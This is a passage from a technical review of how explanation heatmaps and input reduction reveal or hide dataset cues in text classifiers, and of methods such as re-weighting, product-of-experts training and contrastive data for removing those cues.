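Developers often check a classifier by looking at an explanation of an answer, usually a heatmap that colors each word by importance score. An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model used, and plausible if it looks right to a person. If a model relies on a cue such as "is associated", an explanation cannot be both, because the true reason for the answer makes no sense to a person.

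These cues can mislead readers in three ways. Readers may blame the explanation method for a senseless rule that the model does use. They may read a sensible reason into words that contain none. Or they may trust a heatmap because it looks sensible, even though the model would give the same answer without the highlighted words.

### Highlights that look like glitches

In the question about where the Broncos practiced before the Super Bowl, "Broncos" had the lowest importance score of any word. The network kept its answer when the name was removed, so a heatmap that left the name uncolored would be accurate, even though it would look broken. Feng and colleagues therefore blame the model and not the scoring method, which correctly exposed the problem.

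Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, found similar cases in a BERT model that labeled tweets as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. They collected the tokens with the highest importance scores in tweets the model had labeled incorrectly, leaving out words from a list of hate speech terms. The top six were "you", "the", "@", "&", a period and a colon. Replacing one of these with a mask symbol changed 7 to 14 percent of the predictions for tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8 percent for a random token, even though all six would look like noise in a heatmap.

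There is a little direct evidence that people overrule highlights they find senseless. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, asked crowd workers to rate how important a colored word had been to a model, on a scale from 1 to 7. One worker gave a period colored red a 3 and commented that it was unclear why a period would matter. That is a single comment, but the ratings as a whole also suggest that people's own judgment affects how they read a heatmap.

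### Reading sense into random colors

Schuff and colleagues showed 50 crowd workers the same 150 short sentences from reviews, with colors that supposedly indicated how much each word had mattered to a sentiment classifier. The colors were random, and each worker saw different ones. For each sentence, the workers rated how important one randomly chosen word had been to the classifier. Only the word's color should have affected the rating, since it supposedly showed that importance.

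Color had by far the largest effect, but several other properties also mattered:

- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. Longer words had larger colored boxes, which may explain the rise.
- Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings than neutral words of the same color.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Ratings increased over the course of the experiment.

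The effect of a word's meaning is most relevant to nonsensical cues. Schuff and colleagues suggest that workers answered the easier question of what would matter to them instead of the harder question of what influenced the model. A reader who does this will find a random explanation more sensible than it is.

That effect did not recur in a later experiment with 60 people, where the scores came from a real sentiment classifier, but the effect of word length did. Word length also affected the ratings when 25 German speakers rated words for a model presented as a fact checker. In that experiment, a word's position, capitalization and grammatical role also affected the ratings.

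In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) ran a follow-up with 100 crowd workers and 150 Wikipedia sentences, again telling the workers that the model separates fact from non-fact. They confirmed the effect of word length but found no clear effect of position when the colors were random (p = 0.18). The evidence that position matters therefore comes only from the German experiment.

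They also found that the color of neighboring words changes how people read a word's own color. When the colors were random, ratings for a word like "York" moved toward the importance of "New", its left neighbor in a common phrase. But a strongly colored neighbor that was unrelated made the word seem less important. With scores from a real model, the neighbor on the right had more influence within phrases, so the direction of the effect isn't settled.

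These biases could make dataset cues harder to notice. Many words that predict labels in SNLI and FEVER are short, such as "no", "not", "for" and "to", and readers tend to underrate short words. Word length affects their ratings much less than color does, and it had no effect when Schuff and colleagues showed the scores as bars instead of colored boxes.

The experiments measured how people read a color. They did not test what rule people thought the model was following, so the results are only indirect evidence that readers invent sensible reasons.

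Carter and colleagues looked for small sets of pixels that were enough for a network to classify a photograph with at least 90 percent confidence. For a giant panda, the pixels included bamboo. For a pizza, they were mainly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. A reader might accept bamboo as a reasonable clue and reject sky as an error, although the same method found both and neither is part of the object.

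Readers can make up similar stories about text fragments. Both the true and false versions of that COVIDFACT claim contain "is associated", and the classifier labeled the true one "supported". The phrase alone therefore doesn't show that the classifier tends to reject claims about correlations, though a reader could take it that way.

### Heatmaps that change after one deletion

A heatmap can also mislead even when it highlights the right words. Another of Feng and colleagues' examples comes from a paragraph about Death Wish Coffee, which won a free commercial in a contest sponsored by QuickBooks. The question is "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" Input reduction first deleted "contest". In the shortened question, "advertisement" had the highest importance score, which seems sensible. But after input reduction deleted "QuickBooks", the word with the lowest score,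 "advertisement" became the least important word. Input reduction deleted it next, and the network's answer stayed the same.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier labels a claim "refuted", and the claim contains the words "never" and "officially".

| Version of the claim | Confidence in "refuted" |
|---|---|
| Full claim | 0.95 |
| Without "never" | 0.60 |
| Without "officially" | 0.94 |
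| Without either word | 0.92 |

In the full claim, "never" has an importance of 0.35 and "officially" has an importance of 0.01, so a heatmap would color "never" strongly and leave "officially" almost blank. Once "officially" is deleted, the importance of "never" falls to 0.02 (0.94 − 0.92), because the two words interact. Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity, meaning that deleting a word hardly changes the prediction but greatly changes the explanation.

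Even with "officially" in place, deleting "never" leaves the classifier's confidence in "refuted" at 0.60, so if there are two labels, it still answers "refuted". A reader of the first heatmap would probably conclude that the classifier needs "never" to give that answer. But an importance score measures a change in confidence, and a large change may not alter the label.

Importance scores can also be too low when cues duplicate each other, as Zhou, Booth and colleagues point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021). If either of two words in a claim is enough for the model's answer, deleting only one doesn't change the answer. A method that deletes one word at a time would therefore give both words a score of zero, even though the answer depends on having at least one of them.

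Some cues, such as the length of a hypothesis, have no location in the text, so a heatmap cannot mark them. Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out a similar problem with word overlap in HANS. Even a perfect heatmap would highlight every word of the hypothesis, but it would not show readers that overlap with the premise was the reason for the prediction.

Written explanations can leave out a cue too. The explanations that Rao and Callison-Burch collected from GPT-4o-mini mostly pointed to a matching passage. A model could write such an explanation even if a phrase in the claim had also influenced its label. One way to check is to add a cue that changes the model's answer, then see whether the explanation mentions it.

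Carter and colleagues warn against choosing explanation methods because their output matches what people expect. If a model relies only on senseless patterns, a faithful method has to produce senseless explanations. A method that favors human-looking reasons would make users think the model works as intended. This is a logical argument, not an experimental result, but it applies to any test that scores explanations higher for highlighting the words a person would choose.

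### Do highlighting methods find a planted cue?

The usual way to test whether explanations are faithful is to plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the model depends on it, and check whether the explanations highlight it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), using two sets of movie reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity. They inserted made-up tokens into extra training examples and set the labels to match. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In another, a token counted only if a second one was present. In the third, the label depended on the order of two tokens.

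Models trained on data with planted cues correctly labeled at least 99.7 percent of test examples containing a cue, while models trained on the original data scored 50 percent on the same examples. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the answers, so a faithful explanation method should have ranked them highest.

The table shows precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted. Depending on the cue, this counts the top one or two tokens. Each range covers nine combinations of dataset and cue. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word.

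| Scoring method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| LIME | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| Dot product of gradient and embedding | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |

The gradient norm worked best for BERT, though some researchers had considered it unsuitable because it has no sign. The dot product, which Feng and colleagues used, did badly on BERT but better on the LSTM. Their text networks were also built on LSTMs, so the poor result on BERT doesn't undermine their fragments.

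The result is reassuring for Kruengkrai and Yamagishi's work. They used a gradient norm on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, so a strong single-word cue in a claim would probably have ranked high and survived reduction. However, real cues are much weaker than the planted ones, which determined the label every time.

Without a planted cue, a developer can't tell which method to trust. Bastings and colleagues show four heatmaps of one movie review for the same BERT model. The name "eastwood" has the highest score of any word under the gradient norm, a middling score under integrated gradients, and the lowest under LIME and the dot product. Someone who suspected that the model relied on actors' names could find support for concluding either that it did or that it didn't, depending on the method.

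Zhou and colleagues planted a cue much more like the fragments that puzzle readers. They gave beer reviews random labels, then replaced every article with "the" in reviews labeled positive and with "a" in those labeled negative. Only the articles predicted the label, so the model must have relied on them to label over 97 percent of the reviews correctly.

They then looked at the model's attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the model's summary of a text. Many researchers have treated these weights as explanations. The articles made up 7.9 percent of the words and received 8.6 percent of the attention, with an average of 10.3 percent over 11 training runs. A reader looking at the most heavily weighted words would have seen ordinary words about beer and probably concluded that the model understood the reviews.

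Models that first select a few words and then classify the text from those words alone did better. When allowed to select enough words, nearly all of them picked out the articles almost perfectly. But when only the articles in one half of each review predicted the label, the models sometimes selected articles from the other half too. A reader would wrongly think those words mattered.

### Can people find a planted cue?

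Unlike Bastings and colleagues or Zhou and colleagues, Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested their explanations on people, in a small study with nine graduate students who worked on language processing or machine learning. They planted cues in movie reviews by adding certain neutral adjectives to positive reviews, using certain first names only in positive reviews, or linking male pronouns to positive reviews and female pronouns to negative ones. For each of three kinds of explanation, each student saw ten reviews that the model had mislabeled and tried to name the cue. The students could also test the model on their own texts.

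| Explanation | Cues found | Texts tried | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reviews that most influenced the answer | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlighted words in the misclassified review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Highlighted words in the influential training reviews | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Even with the best method, the students missed more than half of the cues, although they knew, unlike an ordinary reader, that there was a cue and that it linked particular words to the sentiment label. With only nine participants, the difference between 31.6 and 47.0 percent is weak evidence that the combined method is better. The students also tried more texts with that method, so some of its advantage may have come from experimenting with the model rather than from the explanation.

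The larger studies used images. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for the three types of heatmap were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model trained to depend on the background.

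Most participants noticed that the second model's heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the model. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels much more firmly, with median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. A model that relies on a cue from the dataset usually gives correct answers on that dataset, so readers can't detect the problem from its predictions in the same way.

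Zhou and colleagues raise a problem with a related test in the 2020 study. The test used pictures in which birds always appeared against the sky and dogs always appeared in a bamboo forest. They found that a model trained on these pictures could classify either the animal alone or the background alone, so a heatmap that highlights a dog is not necessarily wrong.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when people don't know which cue to look for. Using X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to images of one class. They counted a model as dependent on the cue if adding it to images from other classes changed the model's answer to the cue's class more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal only if this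 happened less than 10 percent of the time.

They then measured how similar the heatmaps were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The table shows the results for the hospital tag, as a range across four types of heatmap.

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | Dependent model on tagged images; ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
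| Cause for concern | Dependent and normal models on untagged images | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| False alarm | Dependent and normal models on tagged images | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |

A high value for known-cue detection is good because it means the heatmap highlights the tag. High values on the other two measures are a problem, since the heatmaps then hardly distinguish the dependent model from the normal one.

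When the tag was in the image, the heatmaps highlighted it both for models that relied on it and for models that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the normal model's heatmaps were about as similar to the ideal map (0.73 to 0.81) as the dependent model's. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it, and someone who already suspected the tag could easily reject a sound model.

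The cause-for-concern results are less clear. For three of the four types of heatmap, the similarity between the two models' heatmaps on untagged images was between 0.32 and 0.42, which Adebayo and colleagues regard as weak, so the heatmaps did differ. But an engineer usually has no normal version of the model to compare with, so the difference may be of little practical use. None of the heatmap types reliably revealed that a model depended on a blurred background.

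For the user study, the researchers recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They randomly chose which participants to tell about possible cues. Participants rated dog classifiers from 1 (definitely do not recommend) to 5 (definitely recommend). Some saw heatmaps, some saw the most influential training images, and some saw the results of concept activation, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes. A control group saw only predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

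| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Dependent model, not told | Dependent model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who did not know about possible cues never clearly rejected the dependent model, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who did know, only the concept activation group rejected it, with a median of 2, and only when the cue was visible. Concept activation has an advantage here because a user who knows about the cue can test for it by name.

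Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective for unknown cues. The ratings support a slightly milder conclusion. Among participants who did not know about the cues, those who saw a heatmap or concept activation gave the dependent model a 3, while those who saw only predictions gave it a 4. The explanations seem to have made people doubt the model more, but not enough to reject it. Participants who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3, so their doubt was not specific to the dependent model.

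It is uncertain how well these results apply to text. A hospital tag stands out in an X-ray once someone points to it. But "is associated" is an ordinary phrase that could appear in any claim, so it is more like the blurred background, which was the hardest cue to detect.

### Reduced claims as explanations

No published study appears to have tested how people judge a classifier when given reduced claims as explanations. Feng and colleagues showed fragments to crowd workers, but the workers didn't evaluate the model. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi ran no test with people and instead measured how easy a model is to interpret by counting how often the salient word survived reduction.

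That count measures whether a fragment contains the word a person would look for, so it tests plausibility more than usefulness. "Nothing do" keeps the salient word, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the classifier also needed the rest of the claim about epistemology. "Ators for av irus" has lost its salient word, so a reader could reasonably distrust the classifier, or could dismiss the fragment as a software error.

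Reduced claims have one advantage over heatmaps, which don't show what would happen if several words were missing. A reduced claim comes from a test in which the classifier kept its answer without those words. Since "avoid" is missing from the Raspberry Pi fragment, a reader knows that the classifier could answer "refuted" without it. But the reader could easily assume that the classifier didn't use "avoid" in the full claim, when it may have.

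Researchers could adapt the design of the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues to test this. They could train one fact-verification classifier on data with a planted phrase in the refuted claims and another on the original data. Participants would see reduced claims, heatmaps or only the predictions, and would estimate how well each classifier would do on claims from another source. Only some would know that there might be a cue. The predictions-only group would be essential because people in the 2020 study relied mainly on predictions even when they had heatmaps.

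## Can the cues be removed?

People often miss a cue even when shown an explanation, so researchers have also tried to make cues useless. Some balance the test data so that a cue no longer raises a model's score, and others change the training so that the model doesn't learn the cue.

### Balanced and hard test sets

FEVER pairs the claim that Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers with evidence that refutes it, that he was their point guard for 13 seasons. To balance this example, Schuster and colleagues wrote a second refuted pair with the facts reversed. Its claim is that Johnson played for the Lakers, and its evidence is that he played only for the Giants. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs produces two more pairs, both supported.

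| Claim | Evidence: 13 seasons with the Lakers | Evidence: only the Giants |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson did not play for the Lakers | refuted | supported |
| Johnson played for the Lakers | supported | refuted |

Each claim now appears once with each label, so "did not" no longer predicts the label. Schuster and colleagues did this for 239 FEVER pairs, producing a symmetric test set of 956 pairs. NSMN, the leading system from the FEVER competition, labeled 81.8 percent of FEVER's supported and refuted development claims correctly, but 58.7 percent of the generated pairs. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2 to 58.3 percent.

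The 50 percent expected from guessing may be the wrong baseline for NSMN, because Schuster and colleagues started only from pairs that NSMN had labeled correctly. A model that ignored the evidence and got the original pair right would get only one of the other three right. If the scores cover those three pairs, such a model would score 33 percent, so NSMN must have used the evidence to some extent to reach 58.7 percent. Part of the drop may also come from invented evidence, which appears in half of the pairs and can conflict with what BERT learned from Wikipedia.

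Gururangan and colleagues made a harder test for SNLI from its existing test examples. They called an example easy if their hypothesis-only classifier labeled it correctly and hard otherwise. About a third of the examples were hard. DIIN, one of the best models at the time, scored 86.5 percent overall, 93.4 percent on easy examples and 72.7 percent on hard ones. RoBERTa later scored 91.7 percent overall and 82.7 percent on the same hard subset, according to *HypoNLI*. The gap overstates the models' reliance on cues if hard examples are also harder for people, for instance because their labels are doubtful.

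*HypoNLI* also describes a stricter hard subset, in which every known pattern in the hypothesis points to a wrong label. In one example, the premise describes a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat, and the hypothesis describes a gentleman "with no chest hair" who "wrangles his way through" it. The word "no" suggests contradiction and "his way" suggests neutral, but the label is entailment. RoBERTa scored 75.8 percent on this subset and 98.9 percent on examples where every pattern points to the correct label.

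### Changing the training data

Schuster and colleagues changed how much each existing FEVER claim counts in training, because writing a large balanced training set by hand would have cost too much. Each claim gets a weight of 1 + α, where α is zero or more. For every phrase, they calculate the weighted share of claims containing it that have each label, and take the largest share. They then look for the α values that minimize the sum of these largest shares, with a penalty on large α values.

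In the earlier example, "officially" occurs in 80 refuted claims and 20 supported ones. If each supported claim gets a weight of 4 (α = 3), the two groups count equally, and the refuted share falls from 80 to 50 percent. Real claims contain many phrases, so the weights can't balance every phrase perfectly, but they worked well on FEVER's strongest cues. FEVER has three labels, so the ideal share is a third. The refuted share fell from 0.83 to 0.35 for "did not" and from 0.88 to 0.33 for "failed to".

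Re-weighting raised BERT's accuracy on the generated pairs from 58.3 to 61.6 percent and lowered it on ordinary FEVER claims from 86.2 to 84.6 percent. Some loss is to be expected, because the cues also predict labels in FEVER's development split. The small gain is more surprising, because the strongest word pairs hardly predicted the label after re-weighting. BERT was still 23 points less accurate on the generated pairs than on ordinary claims, so most of the gap must have other causes, such as subtler cues, factual knowledge or the unusual wording of the invented evidence.

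Schuster and colleagues' VITAMINC pairs each claim with contrastive evidence so that the same claim appears with both labels. This removes claim-only cues from the training data, so a model has to notice small differences in the evidence rather than learn which phrases go with which label.

Researchers can also make contrasting examples automatically. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) kept a hypothesis such as "The other men were shuffled around" but replaced its premise with one from a random example, such as "The dog barked". The correct label is then almost always neutral. Training on such pairs often made models more likely to change their answer when the premise changed. However, a random premise is usually unrelated to the hypothesis, so a model could learn to spot unrelated sentences without learning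 to compare related ones.

Filtering deletes training examples whose labels a cue predicts, but it can create a new artifact. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses contain "no" and 800 of them are contradictions. Deleting those 800 leaves only entailed and neutral hypotheses with the word, so a model can learn that "no" rules out contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues give this as a reason not to simply delete the easy examples. Another is that easy examples teach useful facts about language, such as that a dog is an animal. They would prefer to balance cues across the labels, but balancing has limits, given Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument about ever longer phrases.

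*HypoNLI* tested how filtering affects accuracy by removing SNLI training examples whose hypotheses contained patterns of up to three words that strongly predicted a label. For comparison, it separately removed the same number of examples at random. The table shows InferSent's accuracy, in percent, on the full test set and on *HypoNLI*'s own easy and hard subsets.

| Training data kept | Removed by | All | Easy | Hard |
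|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | | 84.5 | 97.2 | 58.9 |
| 67.4% | filter | 82.9 | 90.4 | 60.0 |
| 67.4% | chance | 83.5 | 96.9 | 56.6 |
| 43.8% | filter | 80.9 | 86.4 | 61.5 |
| 43.8% | chance | 82.8 | 96.9 | 56.0 |
| 4.0% | filter | 66.9 | 64.6 | 56.0 |
| 4.0% | chance | 76.4 | 93.8 | 48.7 |

At best, filtering raised accuracy on hard examples by 2.6 points over training on everything, but it lowered overall accuracy by 3.6 points. With the strictest filter, InferSent was less accurate on the easy examples than on the full test set. The patterns that had made those examples easy no longer helped and may have led it to wrong labels.

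### Product of experts

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, keep all the data and change the training method. They first train a limited model that can use only the cue, such as a claim-only classifier. They then train the main model, which sees the whole input, but calculate its loss from both models' predictions. For each label, they multiply the two probabilities, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

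combined probability ∝ main model's probability × limited model's probability

Only the main model learns at this stage, and it works alone after training.

Suppose 100 training claims contain "did not", of which 90 are refuted and 10 supported. A claim-only model has learned to give "refuted" a probability of 0.9 for each of them, while the main model still gives each label 0.5. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.45 for "refuted" and 0.05 for "supported", which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1.

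During training, each example pushes the main model toward the correct label with a strength of 1 minus that label's current probability. This probability is the main model's own in ordinary training and the combined probability in a product of experts.

| Correct label | Claims | Push per claim, ordinary training | Push per claim, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuted | 90 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
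| supported | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Net push toward "refuted" | | 40 | 0 |

In ordinary training, the refuted claims outweigh the supported ones, so the main model learns to treat "did not" as a sign of "refuted". In the product, the effects of the two groups cancel out (90 × 0.1 = 10 × 0.9). The claim-only model already accounts for the phrase, so the main model can lower the loss further only by using something else, such as the evidence.

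Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, trained both models at the same time. BERT's accuracy rose from 56.5 to 66.3 percent on the symmetric FEVER set. The gains were smaller on SNLI's hard subset, from 80.5 to 82.2 percent, and on ordinary FEVER claims, from 86.0 to 86.5 percent.

The FEVER gain was smaller when Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) compared several methods on BERT in *Mind the Trade-off*, averaging five training runs for each method. They used two versions of the symmetric set. All figures are accuracies in percent.

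| Training method | FEVER | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.8 | 57.9 | 64.4 |
| Re-weighting | 85.5 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| Product of experts | 83.3 | 61.7 | 65.5 |
| Learned-mixin | 83.1 | 60.4 | 64.9 |
| Confidence regularization | 86.4 | 60.5 | 66.2 |

In this comparison, the product of experts gained 3.8 points on version 1 and lost 2.5 points on ordinary claims. Utama and colleagues attribute the loss to the main model having less to learn from, because examples that can be solved from the cue alone have little effect on its training.

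Utama and colleagues' own method, confidence regularization, avoids the loss. An ordinary model first assigns probabilities to the possible labels for each training example. The method moves these probabilities closer together when a claim-only model gives the correct label a high probability, and a new model then learns to reproduce the adjusted values. With two labels, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.57 if the claim-only model gave the correct label 0.9, but only falls to 0.91 if it gave that label 0.2. The new model still learns from every example, but it learns to be less confident where a cue is available. With every method they used, however, BERT remained at least 17 points less accurate on the symmetric sets than on ordinary claims.

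Clark and colleagues designed the learned-mixin in the table to fix a weakness in the product. Multiplying the probabilities is justified only if, among examples with the same label, the cue is unrelated to the rest of the input. To test what happens when this condition fails, they added an artificial cue to MNLI, along with a second token that showed when the cue was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel out the limited model. Where the cue was random, it assigned an average probability of 22.5 percent to the label the cue indicated, when an unbiased model would have assigned a third. The learned-mixin lets the main model decide how much the limited model counts in each example, which brought the figure to 34.5 percent. This flexibility did not help on FEVER.

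In April 2026, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* reported results for a small language model on SNLI. Accuracy fell only from 89.30 to 89.10 percent, while the share of answers that matched a hypothesis-only model's fell from 49.85 to 45.00 percent. Despite the title, the method re-weights examples and doesn't multiply predictions. The more confident the hypothesis-only model is about an example, the less that example counts, whether or not the model is right. The method therefore also gives less weight to examples in which a cue points to the wrong label, which are the most useful for unlearning the cue.

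The paper gives two accuracies for the hypothesis-only model, 45.8 and 57.7 percent, but only the lower one fits the other results. The main model is 89.1 percent accurate and agrees with the hypothesis-only model on 45.00 percent of examples. If the hypothesis-only model were 57.7 percent accurate, they would have to agree on at least 46.8 percent. A perfect model would agree with a 45.8 percent accurate one on 45.8 percent of examples, so the observed agreement gives little sign that the main model uses the same cues as the hypothesis-only model. But Gururangan and colleagues' simple classifier scored 67.0 percent on SNLI hypotheses, so the newer hypothesis-only model must have missed many cues, and the agreement figure can't show whether the main model still uses those.

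### Cues that nobody can name

A product of experts can remove only the cues that the limited model uses. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI using a hypothesis-only model as the limited model, BERT's accuracy on hard MNLI examples rose from 77.6 to 79.2 percent. But its accuracy on HANS, which tests for reliance on word overlap, fell from 61.9 to 60.4 percent. Adding a second limited model for word overlap raised the HANS score to 68.0 percent, but the researchers had to know about that cue to do this.

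This is a serious problem for reduced claims, because nobody can say what cue "ators for av irus" contains or build a model that uses only that cue. A claim-only model would not be a substitute on the synthetic part of VITAMINC, because the best it can do there is give both labels a probability of 0.5. Multiplying by 0.5 and rescaling leaves the main model's probabilities unchanged, so the result would be ordinary training. On COVIDFACT, the claim-only model nearly always answered "refuted", so the product would do little more than correct for the label imbalance.

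*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) offers a way around this. Its limited model is a weak learner that trains on the same examples as the main model and picks up whatever biases it finds. Accuracy rose from 55.1 to 60.0 percent on the symmetric FEVER set but fell from 85.6 to 82.0 percent on ordinary claims. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) replaces the single weak learner with one for each label and reports 68.1 percent on a symmetric set and 85.6 percent on ordinary claims. Ordinary BERT scores 6.5 points higher on version 2 of the symmetric set than on version 1, so scores from different papers are comparable only if they used the same version. A weak learner that sees both claim and evidence could in principle find the patterns behind a nonsensical fragment, if they are easy to learn.

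Working with images, Carter and colleagues tried two methods that don't require anyone to identify a cue. One is ensembling, which averages the outputs of several networks. Separately trained networks tend to rely on different patterns, so a pattern that only one of them uses has less influence on the average. An ensemble of five ResNet18 networks scored 96.1 percent on CIFAR-10 and 77.0 percent on corrupted images, compared with 95.2 and 75.1 percent for a single network.

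The other method, input dropout, sets a random fifth of the pixels to zero in both training and testing. ResNet20's accuracy on corrupted images rose from 69.44 to 75.46 percent, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 92.52 to 91.02 percent. Some of the gain may come from training on damaged images, since missing pixels resemble noise.

Both methods also increased the number of pixels a network needed for a confident prediction, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the network relied less on senseless patterns. They describe the improvement as partial and no substitute for better training data. Dropout might not help with text, since training on randomly shortened texts did not lengthen Feng and colleagues' fragments.

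### What partial-input tests can miss

Most of these remedies use a partial-input model to find the cues or to confirm that they are gone. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show that such a model can fail on a dataset that is trivially easy to cheat on. They add one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the combination determines the label:

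| Premise word | Hypothesis word B | Hypothesis word D | Hypothesis word F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every code word appears equally often with each label, so a model that sees only the hypothesis or only the premise cannot use it. But a model that sees both code words can label every example correctly without understanding any of the sentences.

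Feng and colleagues found a milder case in SNLI itself. A hypothesis-only BERT scored 70.1 percent, and adding only the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6 percent, equivalent to correcting 15 percent of its errors. With the noun "camera", for example, the model correctly labeled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction. People who face a camera are often smiling, so the noun gives a person a slight hint, but not enough for a firm answer. Feng and colleagues go a little too far in considering it useless.

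COVIDFACT could contain cues of this kind too, even though its claim-only model found none.

A partial-input model's success can also mislead, because a model given the full input may not use the same cue. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labeled correctly. They kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. She is in a green field in the original premise and on the ox in the middle of the Sahara in the new one, which changes the label from contradiction to entailment.

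RoBERTa labeled about 73 percent of the 300 edited SNLI examples correctly. A model that ignored the premise would have given the same answer as before the edit, and been wrong wherever that answer had been right. RoBERTa's accuracy was 90 percent when a contradiction became an entailment, but only 42 percent when a neutral example became one. It scored 91 percent on ordinary test examples, so cues may still have caused some of its errors on the edited ones.

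Elazar and colleagues give a more qualified answer after testing models on ten datasets with their random premises. A model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer when given an unrelated premise. How reliably models did so depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3 became less likely to change its answer as the number of solved examples in its prompt grew, even though its accuracy improved.

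The distinction still matters in current work. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests models that judge what went wrong in an AI agent's work. It moves a cue to another place in the record but leaves the error where it is. If the model's answer changes, moving the cue must have caused it.

### Do claims still shrink to nonsense?

No published method appears to have stopped input reduction from turning claims into nonsense. Schuster et al., Karimi Mahabadi et al. and Utama et al. tested their remedies by measuring accuracy, and none ran input reduction on the resulting models. Entropy training on fragments lengthens the fragments that input reduction produces, but they often still lack the salient word.

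Removing cues from the claims would probably not be enough, because VITAMINC's claims have no claim-only cues and still shrank the most. Removing a cue can change which words remain, but the classifier still has no way to reject a fragment. Gupta and colleagues added an "invalid" label to MNLI that provides one, and the word removal would stop as soon as the classifier chose that label.

Training against a weak learner is the most promising other remedy because it doesn't require anyone to name the cue. Researchers could train a COVIDFACT classifier this way, reduce the dataset's claims, and count how often the salient word remains.
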